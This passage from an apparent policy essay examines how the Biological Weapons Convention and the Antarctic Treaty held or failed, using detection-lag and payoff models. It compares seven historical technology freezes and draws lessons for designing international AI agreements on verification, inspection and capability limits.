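In April 1974, two years after signing the convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that used medical and industrial biology as cover for weapons work. By one estimate, it eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. CISSM (2019), a presentation from a security research centre at the University of Maryland, says a small directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military side, while a commission in charge of military industry oversaw the whole programme.

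The first strong hint of a Soviet violation came from an accident. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people within weeks. The city had a military microbiology laboratory. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet government answered that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

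The explanation was believable because anthrax does occur in livestock. The KGB had taken the hospital records, and no other country had the right to visit the laboratory. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated the explanation on a visit to the United States and convinced some American scientists.

Matthew Meselson was among those who found the story plausible. He was a Harvard biologist who had earlier encouraged the American government to renounce biological weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden showed that people had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson's team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

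### Fourteen and a half years

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. The convention had come into force in March 1975, so the detection lag was about fourteen and a half years. Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union since Sverdlovsk, but they had not had enough evidence to act.

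Even then, the American and British governments mostly raised the matter in private. In 1992, a senior American official said that Mikhail Gorbachev "ducked" the issue whenever the United States brought it up, according to an account kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments probably didn't want to humiliate Gorbachev in public while they needed his help with nuclear cuts and German reunification.

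Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned the work by decree on 11 April 1992. That September, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted that banned activities had gone on "from 1946 until March 1992". Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, reached the United States that autumn and supplied much more detail.

In the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its testing site and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It agreed to let American and British experts visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples and interview staff. Russian experts would later make similar visits in return. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups. The visits gradually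 ended in the mid-1990s, and foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories. In recent years, the American government has accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The long lag greatly weakened any deterrent. In the simple model of restraint used earlier, with the same discount factor of 0.9, a punishment that comes after 14.5 years counts for

0.9^14.5 ≈ 0.22

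of its full weight. If restraint is worth 3 a year and open rivalry 1, a party keeps to the deal only if cheating is worth less than about 3.55. In other words, the convention could restrain only governments that saw little advantage in the weapons. The model may even flatter it, because the threatened punishment is a return to open rivalry, and the United States had no wish to start making biological weapons again.

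The lack of inspectors also hurt the countries that complied, because they could not prove their compliance. The United States had kept its promise for two decades, but Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He said he changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members tried to strengthen the convention while the Soviet programme was still running. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and research, and expanded the exchange in 1991. The reports are voluntary in practice, many members have never sent them regularly, and nobody checks them.

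In 1991 the members also asked a group of government experts whether verification was scientifically possible. The group reported in 1993, and a conference in 1994 set up negotiations for a legally binding protocol. The resulting draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the convention's proposed verification protocol. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch countries that cheated and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefense research.

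The first argument had some force. Suppose that the world has 10,000 suitable laboratories and 10 of them do weapons work. Inspectors correctly flag 90% of the weapons laboratories and wrongly flag 5% of the others. They then flag

0.9 × 10 = 9 guilty laboratories and 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500 innocent ones,

so fewer than 2% of the laboratories under suspicion have done anything wrong. These figures are invented, but the problem is real wherever peaceful and hostile work look alike.

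On the other hand, inspectors can return, interview people and compare their answers with the accounts. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and large factories, and regular visits would at least have made it much harder to hide. Iraq's experience supports both sides. UN inspectors with exceptional powers arrived in 1991, and Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995, but it did so under pressure from what the inspectors had found.

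The American objection was a better reason to expect little from the protocol than to have no protocol at all. Since 2006 the convention has had a support unit in Geneva, which started with three staff, while the IAEA has about 2,500.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The members took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification, scientific developments, and help for members that come under attack. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

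In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, treated the remark as a political opportunity. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, found little substance in it and noted that it followed more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

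Trump did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly help by searching scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs that a laboratory's work does not match its stated purpose. But a program that searches thousands of innocent laboratories will produce many false alarms, as the inspectors did in the example above, and someone will still need the legal right to inspect the laboratories. In August 2026, the American delegates in Geneva questioned the words "legally-binding" in the working group's passages on verification.

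By the end of that session, members had agreed on 93.5% of the working group's draft report, either formally or in informal talks. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole document, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. Many of the hardest issues remained unresolved, including sanctions, the need for consensus in future bodies and whether verification could be binding. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions. On the first day, delegates reopened paragraphs they had already accepted informally, and the exasperated chairman ended the day's meeting early.

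The draft would create one body to give scientific advice and another to help poorer members use biology for peaceful purposes. It would also set up a group to discuss verification further. The United Nations' *Session Program* schedules the working group's last session for 7-11 December 2026, and members will review the convention again in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether they could do more under the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

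*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover threats that AI makes possible as well as attacks on agriculture and equipment. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The convention's history gives this view some support. Governments could not agree on how to inspect laboratories, and they will find it harder still to agree on how to monitor what people ask AI systems.

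### Was the convention empty?

A sceptic can explain the whole record without crediting the convention. The United States gave up its weapons more than two years before signing. Canada, Sweden and Britain said they had none and did not intend to make any. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons and built them. On this view, the convention bound only countries that would have gone without the weapons anyway, as some critics say of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

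Guthrie disagrees. He concedes that the convention is weak, but points out that biological weapons have not spread as many people feared fifty years ago, and he gives the convention a major part of the credit. No government today admits to having such weapons or claims a right to use them. The Soviet Union's elaborate secrecy also suggests that open defiance would have harmed it in some way, although it had military reasons for secrecy as well.

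Events after 1992 seem to favour Guthrie slightly. Governments learned that the Soviet Union had cheated on an enormous scale and escaped serious punishment, yet no country used this as a reason to leave the convention. The weapons' low military value could also explain this. But that value may rise as biology advances, and a tempted government would still have to break a promise, change its own laws and recruit scientists who regard the work as a crime. The convention did very little to restrain the Soviet Union, which was determined to have the weapons, but it probably kept some undecided governments from pursuing them, though nobody can say how many.

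The nuclear powers benefited most, because the convention discouraged poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. Drug companies and defence laboratories also benefited, because the convention did not subject them to inspections. It has been in force for more than half a century, but it did not restrain Soviet weapons work for the first seventeen years.

### What the case suggests for AI

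A ban on work that is easy to hide and closely resembles civilian work can remain in force while a major party violates it. Suppose governments agreed never to train AI systems to attack one another's power grids. A team testing its own country's grid for weaknesses would need much the same skills, data and computers as a team preparing an attack. The treaty could go decades without a proven violation, and its members might mistakenly conclude that it was working.

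Negotiators of an AI treaty could reduce the danger by combining a ban on hostile purposes, like Article I, with a limit on computing power, which outsiders can measure. The limit would be easier to check than the ban, but it would go out of date as technology changes, while the ban would stay relevant. Inspectors could use the limit as a reason to visit and then look for violations of the ban.

Negotiators of an AI treaty would do well to settle the right to inspect before the treaty comes into force. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect without one, so every member that disliked inspection, including any that was cheating, had a say in whether to add it later. A complaints body should also be able to investigate without the consent of the accused.

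Pasechnik revealed far more about the Soviet program than outsiders had learned in a decade of suspicion. An AI agreement could give engineers and officials a confidential way to report violations to an international body, and member states could promise asylum to those who do. A government set on cheating would try to stop its people from making such reports, but it would have to worry that any employee who knew about the violation might report it.

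## The Antarctic Treaty

The Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and suspends a long dispute over who owns it. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, and it came into force in 1961. It now has 58 members, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), and none has left. The freeze has held on land for 65 years, but in the surrounding ocean, where fishing is profitable, the governments in charge have not agreed on a new protected area for a decade.

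### Seven claims and two superpowers

Between 1908 and the 1940s, Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway each claimed part of Antarctica. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, the part nearest South America. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims. Both maintained a "basis of claim" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020), meaning they reserved the right to claim territory later.

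A country could strengthen its claim in international law by behaving like the territory's government, so claimants built huts, opened post offices and issued stamps. Ignoring a rival's hut could look like accepting the rival's claim. In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of British men who had come to rebuild a base. In 1953 British marines dismantled Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but neither Argentina nor Chile accepted the court's authority.

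The superpowers were also active in Antarctica. The United States sent about 4,700 men on a naval expedition in 1946-47, and from 1956 the Soviet Union built stations on land that Australia claimed. Australian officials worried that the Soviets would use the stations for military purposes.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Antarctic Treaty* (2013) traces the treaty to the International Geophysical Year of 1957-58, a scientific project during which twelve countries worked in Antarctica. They agreed informally that this research would not count for or against anyone's territorial claim. President Eisenhower then invited the other eleven countries to make the arrangement permanent. Diplomats from the twelve countries met about sixty times in private before the formal conference opened in Washington.

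### How Article IV works

Under the first part of Article IV, a country that joins the treaty does not give up its territorial claim or change its position on other countries' claims. Argentina and Britain can keep claiming the same land, and the United States can keep recognising neither claim.

The second part forbids new or larger claims while the treaty is in force. It also makes anything a country does in Antarctica during that time irrelevant to ownership. A new station therefore no longer strengthens a claim, and a government can leave a rival's station alone without weakening its own claim. This removed the main reason for the contest of the 1950s.

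Some governments kept preparing in case the treaty ended. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in January 1978 she had the first baby known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. Chile later arranged births at one of its own bases. None of these births had any legal effect under Article IV.

The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support research. It bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. According to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, every station is open to inspection at all times, as are ships and aircraft where they load and unload. The treaty has no inspectorate, but its consultative parties may send inspectors. These are the twelve original signatories and any later members that carry out substantial research in Antarctica. They make the treaty's decisions by consensus, so each has a veto.

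Leaving the Antarctic Treaty is harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member may withdraw only if the others adopt an amendment that fails to take effect within two years, and the member must then give two years' notice. Any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review the treaty since 1991, but none has done so.

### From a mining agreement to a mining ban

The 1959 treaty did not mention mining, which nobody could then do in Antarctica at a profit. After oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, the consultative parties decided to agree on mining rules before anyone found deposits worth mining. In 1988 they finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls.

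The minerals convention never came into force. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* says Australia, joined by France, played a pivotal part in abandoning it. The convention needed the support of all the countries with territorial claims in Antarctica, so the two countries' refusal was enough to stop it. In early 1989 an Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, which made it harder to argue that companies could extract oil safely among icebergs. Some Australian ministers also disliked that the convention did not guarantee Australia royalties from land it claimed.

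The members instead signed the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement, on 4 October 1991. It came into force on 14 January 1998. Article 7 bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the mining ban has no time limit, and the belief that it expires in 2048 is a common misconception. Until 2048, the ban can be lifted only if all the consultative parties agree. From that year, any one of them may request a conference to review the protocol.

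Under Article 25 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 2019), lifting the ban at such a conference requires a majority of the members, including at least 20 (three-quarters) of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. The change would take effect only after all 26 had ratified it, and the ban would stay until binding rules on mining were in force to replace it.

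The negotiators added one way around these conditions because the United States did not want to be bound forever by other countries' vetoes. If a review conference votes to change the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years, any member may give two years' notice and leave the protocol. The earliest a member could leave this way is about 2053, and most of the 26 would first have to vote for a change. The ban does not end automatically in 2048, despite the myth that it does, but Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* is right to warn that it is not immune to pressure.

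### Why has it lasted?

The simplest explanation for why the treaty has held is that Antarctica was not worth fighting over. Ice about two kilometres thick covers most of the rock, ships can reach many stations only in summer, and *False Fears*, an essay on the supposed expiry of the mining ban, describes ideas about the continent's mineral wealth as mostly assumption. A country that broke the treaty would have spent a great deal and gained very little.

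The distance of any reward also made promises cheap. Suppose that Antarctic oil would be worth 100 to a country on the day it could start pumping, and that, as in the earlier examples, a payoff a year away counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today. The oil is then worth

100 × 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5 today if pumping is fifty years off, and 100 × 0.9^10 ≈ 35 if it is ten years off.

A government gives up almost nothing by renouncing the oil in the first case and a good deal in the second. It also cannot be sure that it will be the one to benefit from the oil fifty years ahead. But if a country makes its promise when the oil is worth 0.5, keeping that promise forty years later means giving up 35, so an early freeze still needs rules that make it hard to undo.

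Low stakes do not fully explain the treaty, because governments in the 1950s did not treat the stakes as low. They sent warships and marines, and they did not know whether the continent held uranium or would make a useful missile base.

High costs and inspection helped to limit that uncertainty. Only a government with ships and aircraft can operate in Antarctica, and it cannot easily hide a base that needs supplies every year. A military base would probably be detected within a season or two, whereas the Soviet germ weapons programme took fourteen and a half years to detect. Rivals also still inspect one another's stations. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), the United States inspected sites in January 2026 that included Chinese, Russian, Indian and Australian stations, and the other members welcomed its report.

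Inspection can show that a country is complying with a treaty, but it cannot make the country content with the terms. In 1982 Britain and Argentina, whose Antarctic claims overlap, fought a war over the Falkland Islands, not far north of those claims. Neither country left the Antarctic Treaty or carried the war into the area it covers, and both kept attending Antarctic meetings that year. Article IV probably helped, because it meant neither government had to tell its voters that it had given up Antarctic territory. By contrast, Japan's admirals could see from the ratio in the naval treaties that their country ranked lower.

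The freeze seems to have been easy to agree because little of value was at stake, and to have survived later quarrels because of Article IV. It is less clear that Article IV would hold if a company found a large, accessible oilfield. The closest evidence comes from the ocean, where the same governments have resources to sell.

### Krill and the consensus rule

A separate 1980 convention set up the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) to manage fishing. It has 27 members and decides by consensus. In 2009 it committed to creating a network of protected areas across the Southern Ocean. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that the commission has created only two, the second in the Ross Sea in 2016.

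At the commission's meeting in October 2026, Argentina and Chile, which claim some of the same land, jointly proposed to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula. China and Russia blocked the plan, as they had before, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. China proposed its own reserve farther east and a new definition of protected areas that would limit their size and duration and could allow fishing inside them. Walters (2026) finds in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* that China's proposed rules mirror changes Russia had already pushed for.

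The Chinese proposal can also be read more hopefully. By proposing a reserve, China has at least accepted that reserves can exist, though its definition could leave them with little force. EFE's *Termina sin acuerdo la reunión en Tasmania para ampliar la protección* (2026) quotes Zac Goldsmith, a former British environment minister, who thinks the stalemate may be starting to break. Members agreed to keep negotiating before the next meeting.

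Much of the dispute is about krill, small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat and that companies turn into fish feed and omega-3 pills. The catch rose from about 126,000 tonnes in 2009 to the limit of 620,000 tonnes in 2025. ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026) reports that the fishery closed early in two consecutive years, on 1 August 2025 and 12 August 2026. A rule that had spread the catch over several areas lapsed in 2024 because members could not agree to renew or replace it. Norway and China have the two largest fleets, and Norway has since asked for a higher limit.

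The industry reasonably argues that the total is small. The limit is less than 1% of the 63 million tonnes of krill that scientists estimated in 2019, according to The Fish Site, a trade publication. ORCA, a conservation charity, responds that it matters where and when the boats fish. A catch that is small across 3.5 million square kilometres can still harm a penguin colony if most of the fleet fishes where the colony feeds.

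These disputes support the view that the land freeze owes a lot to low stakes, but the comparison is imperfect. Governments agreed to the Ross Sea reserve even though boats fished there, and relations between Russia and the West have worsened a lot since 2016.

The deadlock has also spread to matters where little money is at stake. At the treaty's own annual meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026, most members wanted special protection for the emperor penguin, which scientists had just classed as endangered. The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports that China called the step premature and Russia sided with it. Members have also struggled to regulate tourism, which grew from 6,000 or 7,000 visitors a year in the late 1990s to almost 120,000 in the 2024-25 season. A 2005 annex that would make operators liable for environmental emergencies is still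 not in force.

Surveys for oil and gas are harder to judge. Russian ships have used sound waves for decades to map the rock under the Southern Ocean, and in 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard evidence that these surveys pointed to oil and gas equivalent to roughly 500 billion barrels of oil. Nobody has drilled to check the estimate. Russia says the work is scientific, which Article 7 allows. Geologists and oil prospectors can use the same equipment, so inspectors have to judge what the work is for, a problem that negotiators failed to solve in the Biological Weapons Convention.

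### A club that grew

Critics can fairly say that the treaty began as a club. Twelve governments made rules for a tenth of the world's land without consulting other countries. In 1983 Malaysia argued at the United Nations that Antarctica should belong to everyone. Countries that joined without a research programme could attend meetings but had no part in decisions, which caused some of the same resentment as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

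The treaty's members protected it partly by admitting their critics. India and Brazil became consultative parties in 1983 and China in 1985, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. There are now 29 consultative parties, which contain 55% of the world's people according to Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*. However, the entry requirement still favours countries that can afford polar research.

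In principle, admission to consultative status should depend only on a country's research, but members have recently blocked applicants for political reasons. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied in 2026 and failed. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus, Russia's ally, while China and Russia have blocked Canada. Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* says that Türkiye seemed to come close in private talks. If good research no longer earns a country a vote, the treaty's members will lose their best answer to the charge that it is an exclusive club.

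The original members gained the most. The claimants kept their claims without having to defend them, and the superpowers could work anywhere on the continent without recognising anyone's ownership. Scientists could move around the continent with few border restrictions. Countries that never sent an expedition also benefited, since they avoided an arms race and nuclear tests in the far south. The main losers so far are companies that might have mined there, though nobody knows whether mining would have been profitable.

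### Agreeing on AI limits early

The Antarctic record suggests that governments should look for limits on AI capabilities that they can agree on before anyone profits from those capabilities. They could promise, for example, never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. A government that has no such system, and doesn't much want one, gives up little by promising. Companies that already earn large sums from a capability will resist a limit on it, as the krill fleets do, so each year of delay probably makes agreement harder.

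Article IV could also be a useful model for rivals with a dispute they cannot settle. China objects to American restrictions on chip exports, and the United States considers them necessary for its security. An inspection agreement between them could state that joining it neither accepts nor weakens either position, and that nothing either country does under the agreement will count as evidence for one side. The two governments could then start inspections without settling the argument over chips. This works only for disputes that can wait, as the Antarctic claims could because nobody was in a hurry to use the land.

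The krill fishery closed at its limit of 620,000 tonnes in both years even though members were deadlocked, because they had agreed on the limit in advance and it needed no further vote. The rule that spread out the catch needed renewal, and it lapsed when members could not agree. AI safety limits would be safer if they stayed in force without renewal. An agreement could require developers to stop at a measured level of capability until members approved new conditions, so that a government that blocked a decision would prolong the limit instead of ending it.

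## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven freezes. Legal life is how long a restriction was formally in force, and effective life is a rough estimate of how long it changed behaviour.

| Case | Frozen activity | Enforcer | Legal life | Effective life | Main beneficiary | Cause of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa firearms controls | War among the lords; new weapon designs | The shogunate, with the lords' help | 1607 to the 1860s, about 260 years | About 250 years | The Tokugawa family | Foreign warships from 1853 |
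| Ming sea ban | Private sea trade | The court and its coastal officials | 1371-1567, 196 years | About 80 years, in two spells | The court, later the smugglers' protectors | Rising profits and corrupt officials |
| Craft guilds | Entry to trades; some new machines | Masters, backed by governments | Up to about 700 years | Until about 1650 in England, into the 1800s in Württemberg | Guild masters | Rural industry, rival states, abolition by decree |
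| Naval treaties | Battleship building; smaller warships from 1930 | The signatories themselves | 1923-1936, 13 years | About 15 years | Britain and the United States | Japanese resentment and rivalry over East Asia |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors and the great powers | Since 1970, 56 years | Probably most of that time | The five nuclear-weapon states | Nuclear-armed outsiders, broken promises, war in Iran |
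| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ and toxin weapons | Nobody in practice | Since 1975, 51 years | None on Soviet work before 1992; uncertain elsewhere | The nuclear powers | Secret Soviet cheating |
| Antarctic Treaty | Territorial claims and military bases; later mining | Members, who inspect one another | Since 1961, 65 years | All 65 years on land | The twelve founders | Little on land so far; deadlock over fishing |

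A better test of durability than length alone is whether a freeze lasted at least fifty years and worked for most of them. The Ming ban, for example, changed behaviour for longer than the Antarctic Treaty has existed, but people ignored it for most of the time it was in force. The Tokugawa controls and the Antarctic Treaty meet both conditions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably does too, as do the guilds in the regions where they stayed strong. The Ming ban and the naval treaties do not. The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to place, because it failed completely to restrain the Soviet Union but may have restrained others.

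### Enforcers and outsiders

An enforcer with overwhelming power may explain why some freezes last, but it does not explain every case. The Tokugawa shoguns fit this explanation well. The Ming emperors had just as much authority over their subjects and still could not stop the smuggling. Nobody has overwhelming power in Antarctica, yet the freeze on land has held. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed case, because the United States could make Taiwan stop its weapons work but nobody could make North Korea stop.

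Japan and China probably differed because of who enforced the rules. Japanese lords benefited when their subjects depended on them for guns and protection, while Chinese coastal officials made money by ignoring violations. Even a powerful ruler needs officials who would lose something if the freeze failed.

The absence of outside competitors is another possible explanation for why some freezes lasted, but it fits only some of the cases. Outsiders ended the Tokugawa halt in weapon design, and weavers in Basel and the Netherlands kept using the ribbon loom while guilds had it banned elsewhere. Every country active in Antarctica in the 1950s signed the Antarctic Treaty. But the naval treaties included the five strongest navies and still collapsed from within, and the worst violator of the Biological Weapons Convention had helped to write it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived for decades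 with India, Pakistan and Israel outside it.

An outsider seems to do the most damage when it competes directly with everyone inside the freeze. Basel ribbons could undersell guild weavers in any market they reached, and Perry's ships threatened all of Japan. But India's bomb mainly alarmed Pakistan and China, so most other countries had no new reason to build one.

### Detection and the size of the prize

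The simple model of restraint at the start predicts that slow detection undermines a freeze. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about restraint between two leading AI powers, argues that an agreement holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. This condition fits the cases better than detection lag alone. The lord of Sendai could hide his gun works for generations without threatening the shogun, but the Soviet Union had time to build an enormous germ weapons programme.

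Quick detection is not enough, however. Ming officials knew about the smuggling, and other governments had more than ten years' warning of North Korea's bomb. Japan could escape the naval limits without cheating, by giving notice and leaving.

How much people stood to gain by breaking the limits explains more. Tokugawa lords had little to gain from better guns while the country was at peace, and nobody has yet found a way to profit from mining Antarctica. The Ming ban came under the most strain after Japan's new silver mines made smuggling far more profitable. The naval limits became harder for Japan to accept as its ambitions in East Asia grew.

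The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because a bomb has always been very valuable to a frightened government, yet most governments have gone without one. Parties can also value the same technology differently. Nixon's government thought it hardly needed biological weapons, while Soviet leaders thought them worth a vast secret programme.

A historian can easily make this explanation circular by inferring from an unbroken freeze that the prize was small. It is safer to measure the prize independently, as with the price of Chinese silk in Japan. Comparing land and sea in Antarctica gives the best evidence, better than comparing Antarctica with Ming China, because the governments involved are mostly the same. They have kept the freeze on land, where there is no money to be made, but let an important rule on krill fishing lapse at sea.

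### Gains for the restrained, and room to change the rules

A freeze might also last because the people it restrains get something from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. Japan's objection to the naval ratio supports this. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty locks in the lead of five countries and has lasted more than four times as long as the Washington treaty.

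The weaker parties to the two treaties differed in what they thought they were getting. Countries without nuclear weapons have mostly valued the assurance that their neighbours won't build them either, while many Japanese officers saw only a smaller fleet. Whether a freeze lasts depends on whether the people who could end it believe they benefit from it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* includes a model in which both countries are better off if both show restraint, because restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development while preserving each side's share of strategic control. This result depends on the payoffs the model assumes, and it might not hold if one country objects to the shares themselves, as Japan's admirals did.

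The guilds are the clearest exception. They offered their many losers nothing and still lasted, because the losers were too scattered to end them. The Ming court also offered coastal merchants nothing, but the merchants had ships, money and friends in office to help them resist. States drafting a treaty have less room to ignore losers than the guilds did, because a dissatisfied state can usually leave.

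The cases give little support to the last explanation, that durable freezes have a good procedure for amendment. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried for decades without success to add inspections. The naval powers revised their limits in 1930, which made the quarrel inside the Japanese navy public. Guild masters could rewrite their own rules and often did, to keep more people out.

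Separate agreements that supplement the original treaty, such as the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections and the Madrid Protocol on Antarctic mining, seem to have helped more. But this may be reverse causation, since governments are more willing to add to a treaty they value.

### How much can seven cases show?

The best two of the six explanations are a prize that stays small and gains for the parties being restrained. On a generous reading, each fits about five of the seven cases, but a fit that good would happen by chance often enough that it is weak evidence.

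Suppose that none of the six explanations has anything to do with durability, so that each has an even chance of fitting any given case. The chance that a particular explanation fits at least five of the seven is

(21 + 7 + 1) / 2^7 = 29/128 ≈ 23%,

where 21, 7 and 1 are the numbers of ways to fit exactly five, six and seven cases. The chance that at least one of the six explanations does so is

1 − (99/128)^6 ≈ 79%,

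and the chance that at least two do is about 41%. The count of fits is therefore weak evidence. Evidence about how a particular freeze worked or failed, such as the contrast between Antarctic land and krill, deserves more weight.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation suggests because the cases are not independent. Governments negotiated the three surviving treaties between 1959 and 1972, during the Cold War, and the same two superpowers led the talks or played a large part in them. Nobody knows how long the treaties will last. The guilds count as one case, although there were thousands of them and they varied greatly.

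The sample is also biased towards famous freezes, which makes freezes look more durable than they usually are. People may underestimate how often governments and companies hold back, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records.

Even where records survive, the motive is often unclear. A government may have given up a weapon because it was dangerous, because it was expensive or because it did not work. Only cases of the first kind provide much evidence about whether people can resist a technology they want.

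### Maas's list of paths not taken

Matthijs Maas, who researched AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has tried to correct for the missing records by collecting cases of technological delay and restraint. He has said the list contains about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts some of the delays by cause. In some cases, nobody noticed an opportunity. People had woven cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. In others, people misunderstood the law. For centuries, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Early choices could also deprive an alternative of money, as when computing hardware and funding favoured symbolic AI over neural networks.

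Maas also lists projects that governments deliberately abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

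Maas argues that people assume the technology in such cases was never viable. He admits that this is sometimes true, and that other projects failed because of political instability or infighting. In a few cases, he finds, restraint seems to have reflected real concern about risk, treaty commitments, a country's reputation or public pressure. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from narrow self-interest.

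The abandoned nuclear programmes are Maas's best evidence, because everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked. Many of the other examples were not freezes. Nobody was trying to stop the flying shuttle, and Teller's bomb may have been too large to be useful. The essay also describes Tokugawa policy as a 250-year ban on firearms, a popular account that historians of Japan reject. One mistaken entry does not discredit a list that Maas calls unfinished, but it does mean that readers should not count all 160 candidates as confirmed cases.

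Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to a culture that saw petrol cars as more masculine and adventurous. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, thought weak batteries were a far likelier cause and pointed to a graph in which battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. He wanted to know for each case whether culture or technical and economic limits had caused the delay. That is the right question, but the two can be hard to separate, because an electric car's short range affected both what it could do and how buyers saw it.

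### Temptations that people resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, uses a stricter test. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because they were concerned about harms that would not directly affect them. This should exclude technologies that nobody wanted or that did not work.

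Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the losses from each refusal. Cooling the planet through geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments. Countries that resisted nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and thousands of lives, presumably to dirtier fuels. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. By this estimate, using them early in the COVID-19 pandemic would have saved at least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives.

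AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially where regulation backs them up. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have lost its standing in medicine, which might have hurt it more than any fine. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself, because countries that build few reactors learn little about building them cheaply, so reactors stay expensive.

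Norms can also break quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.
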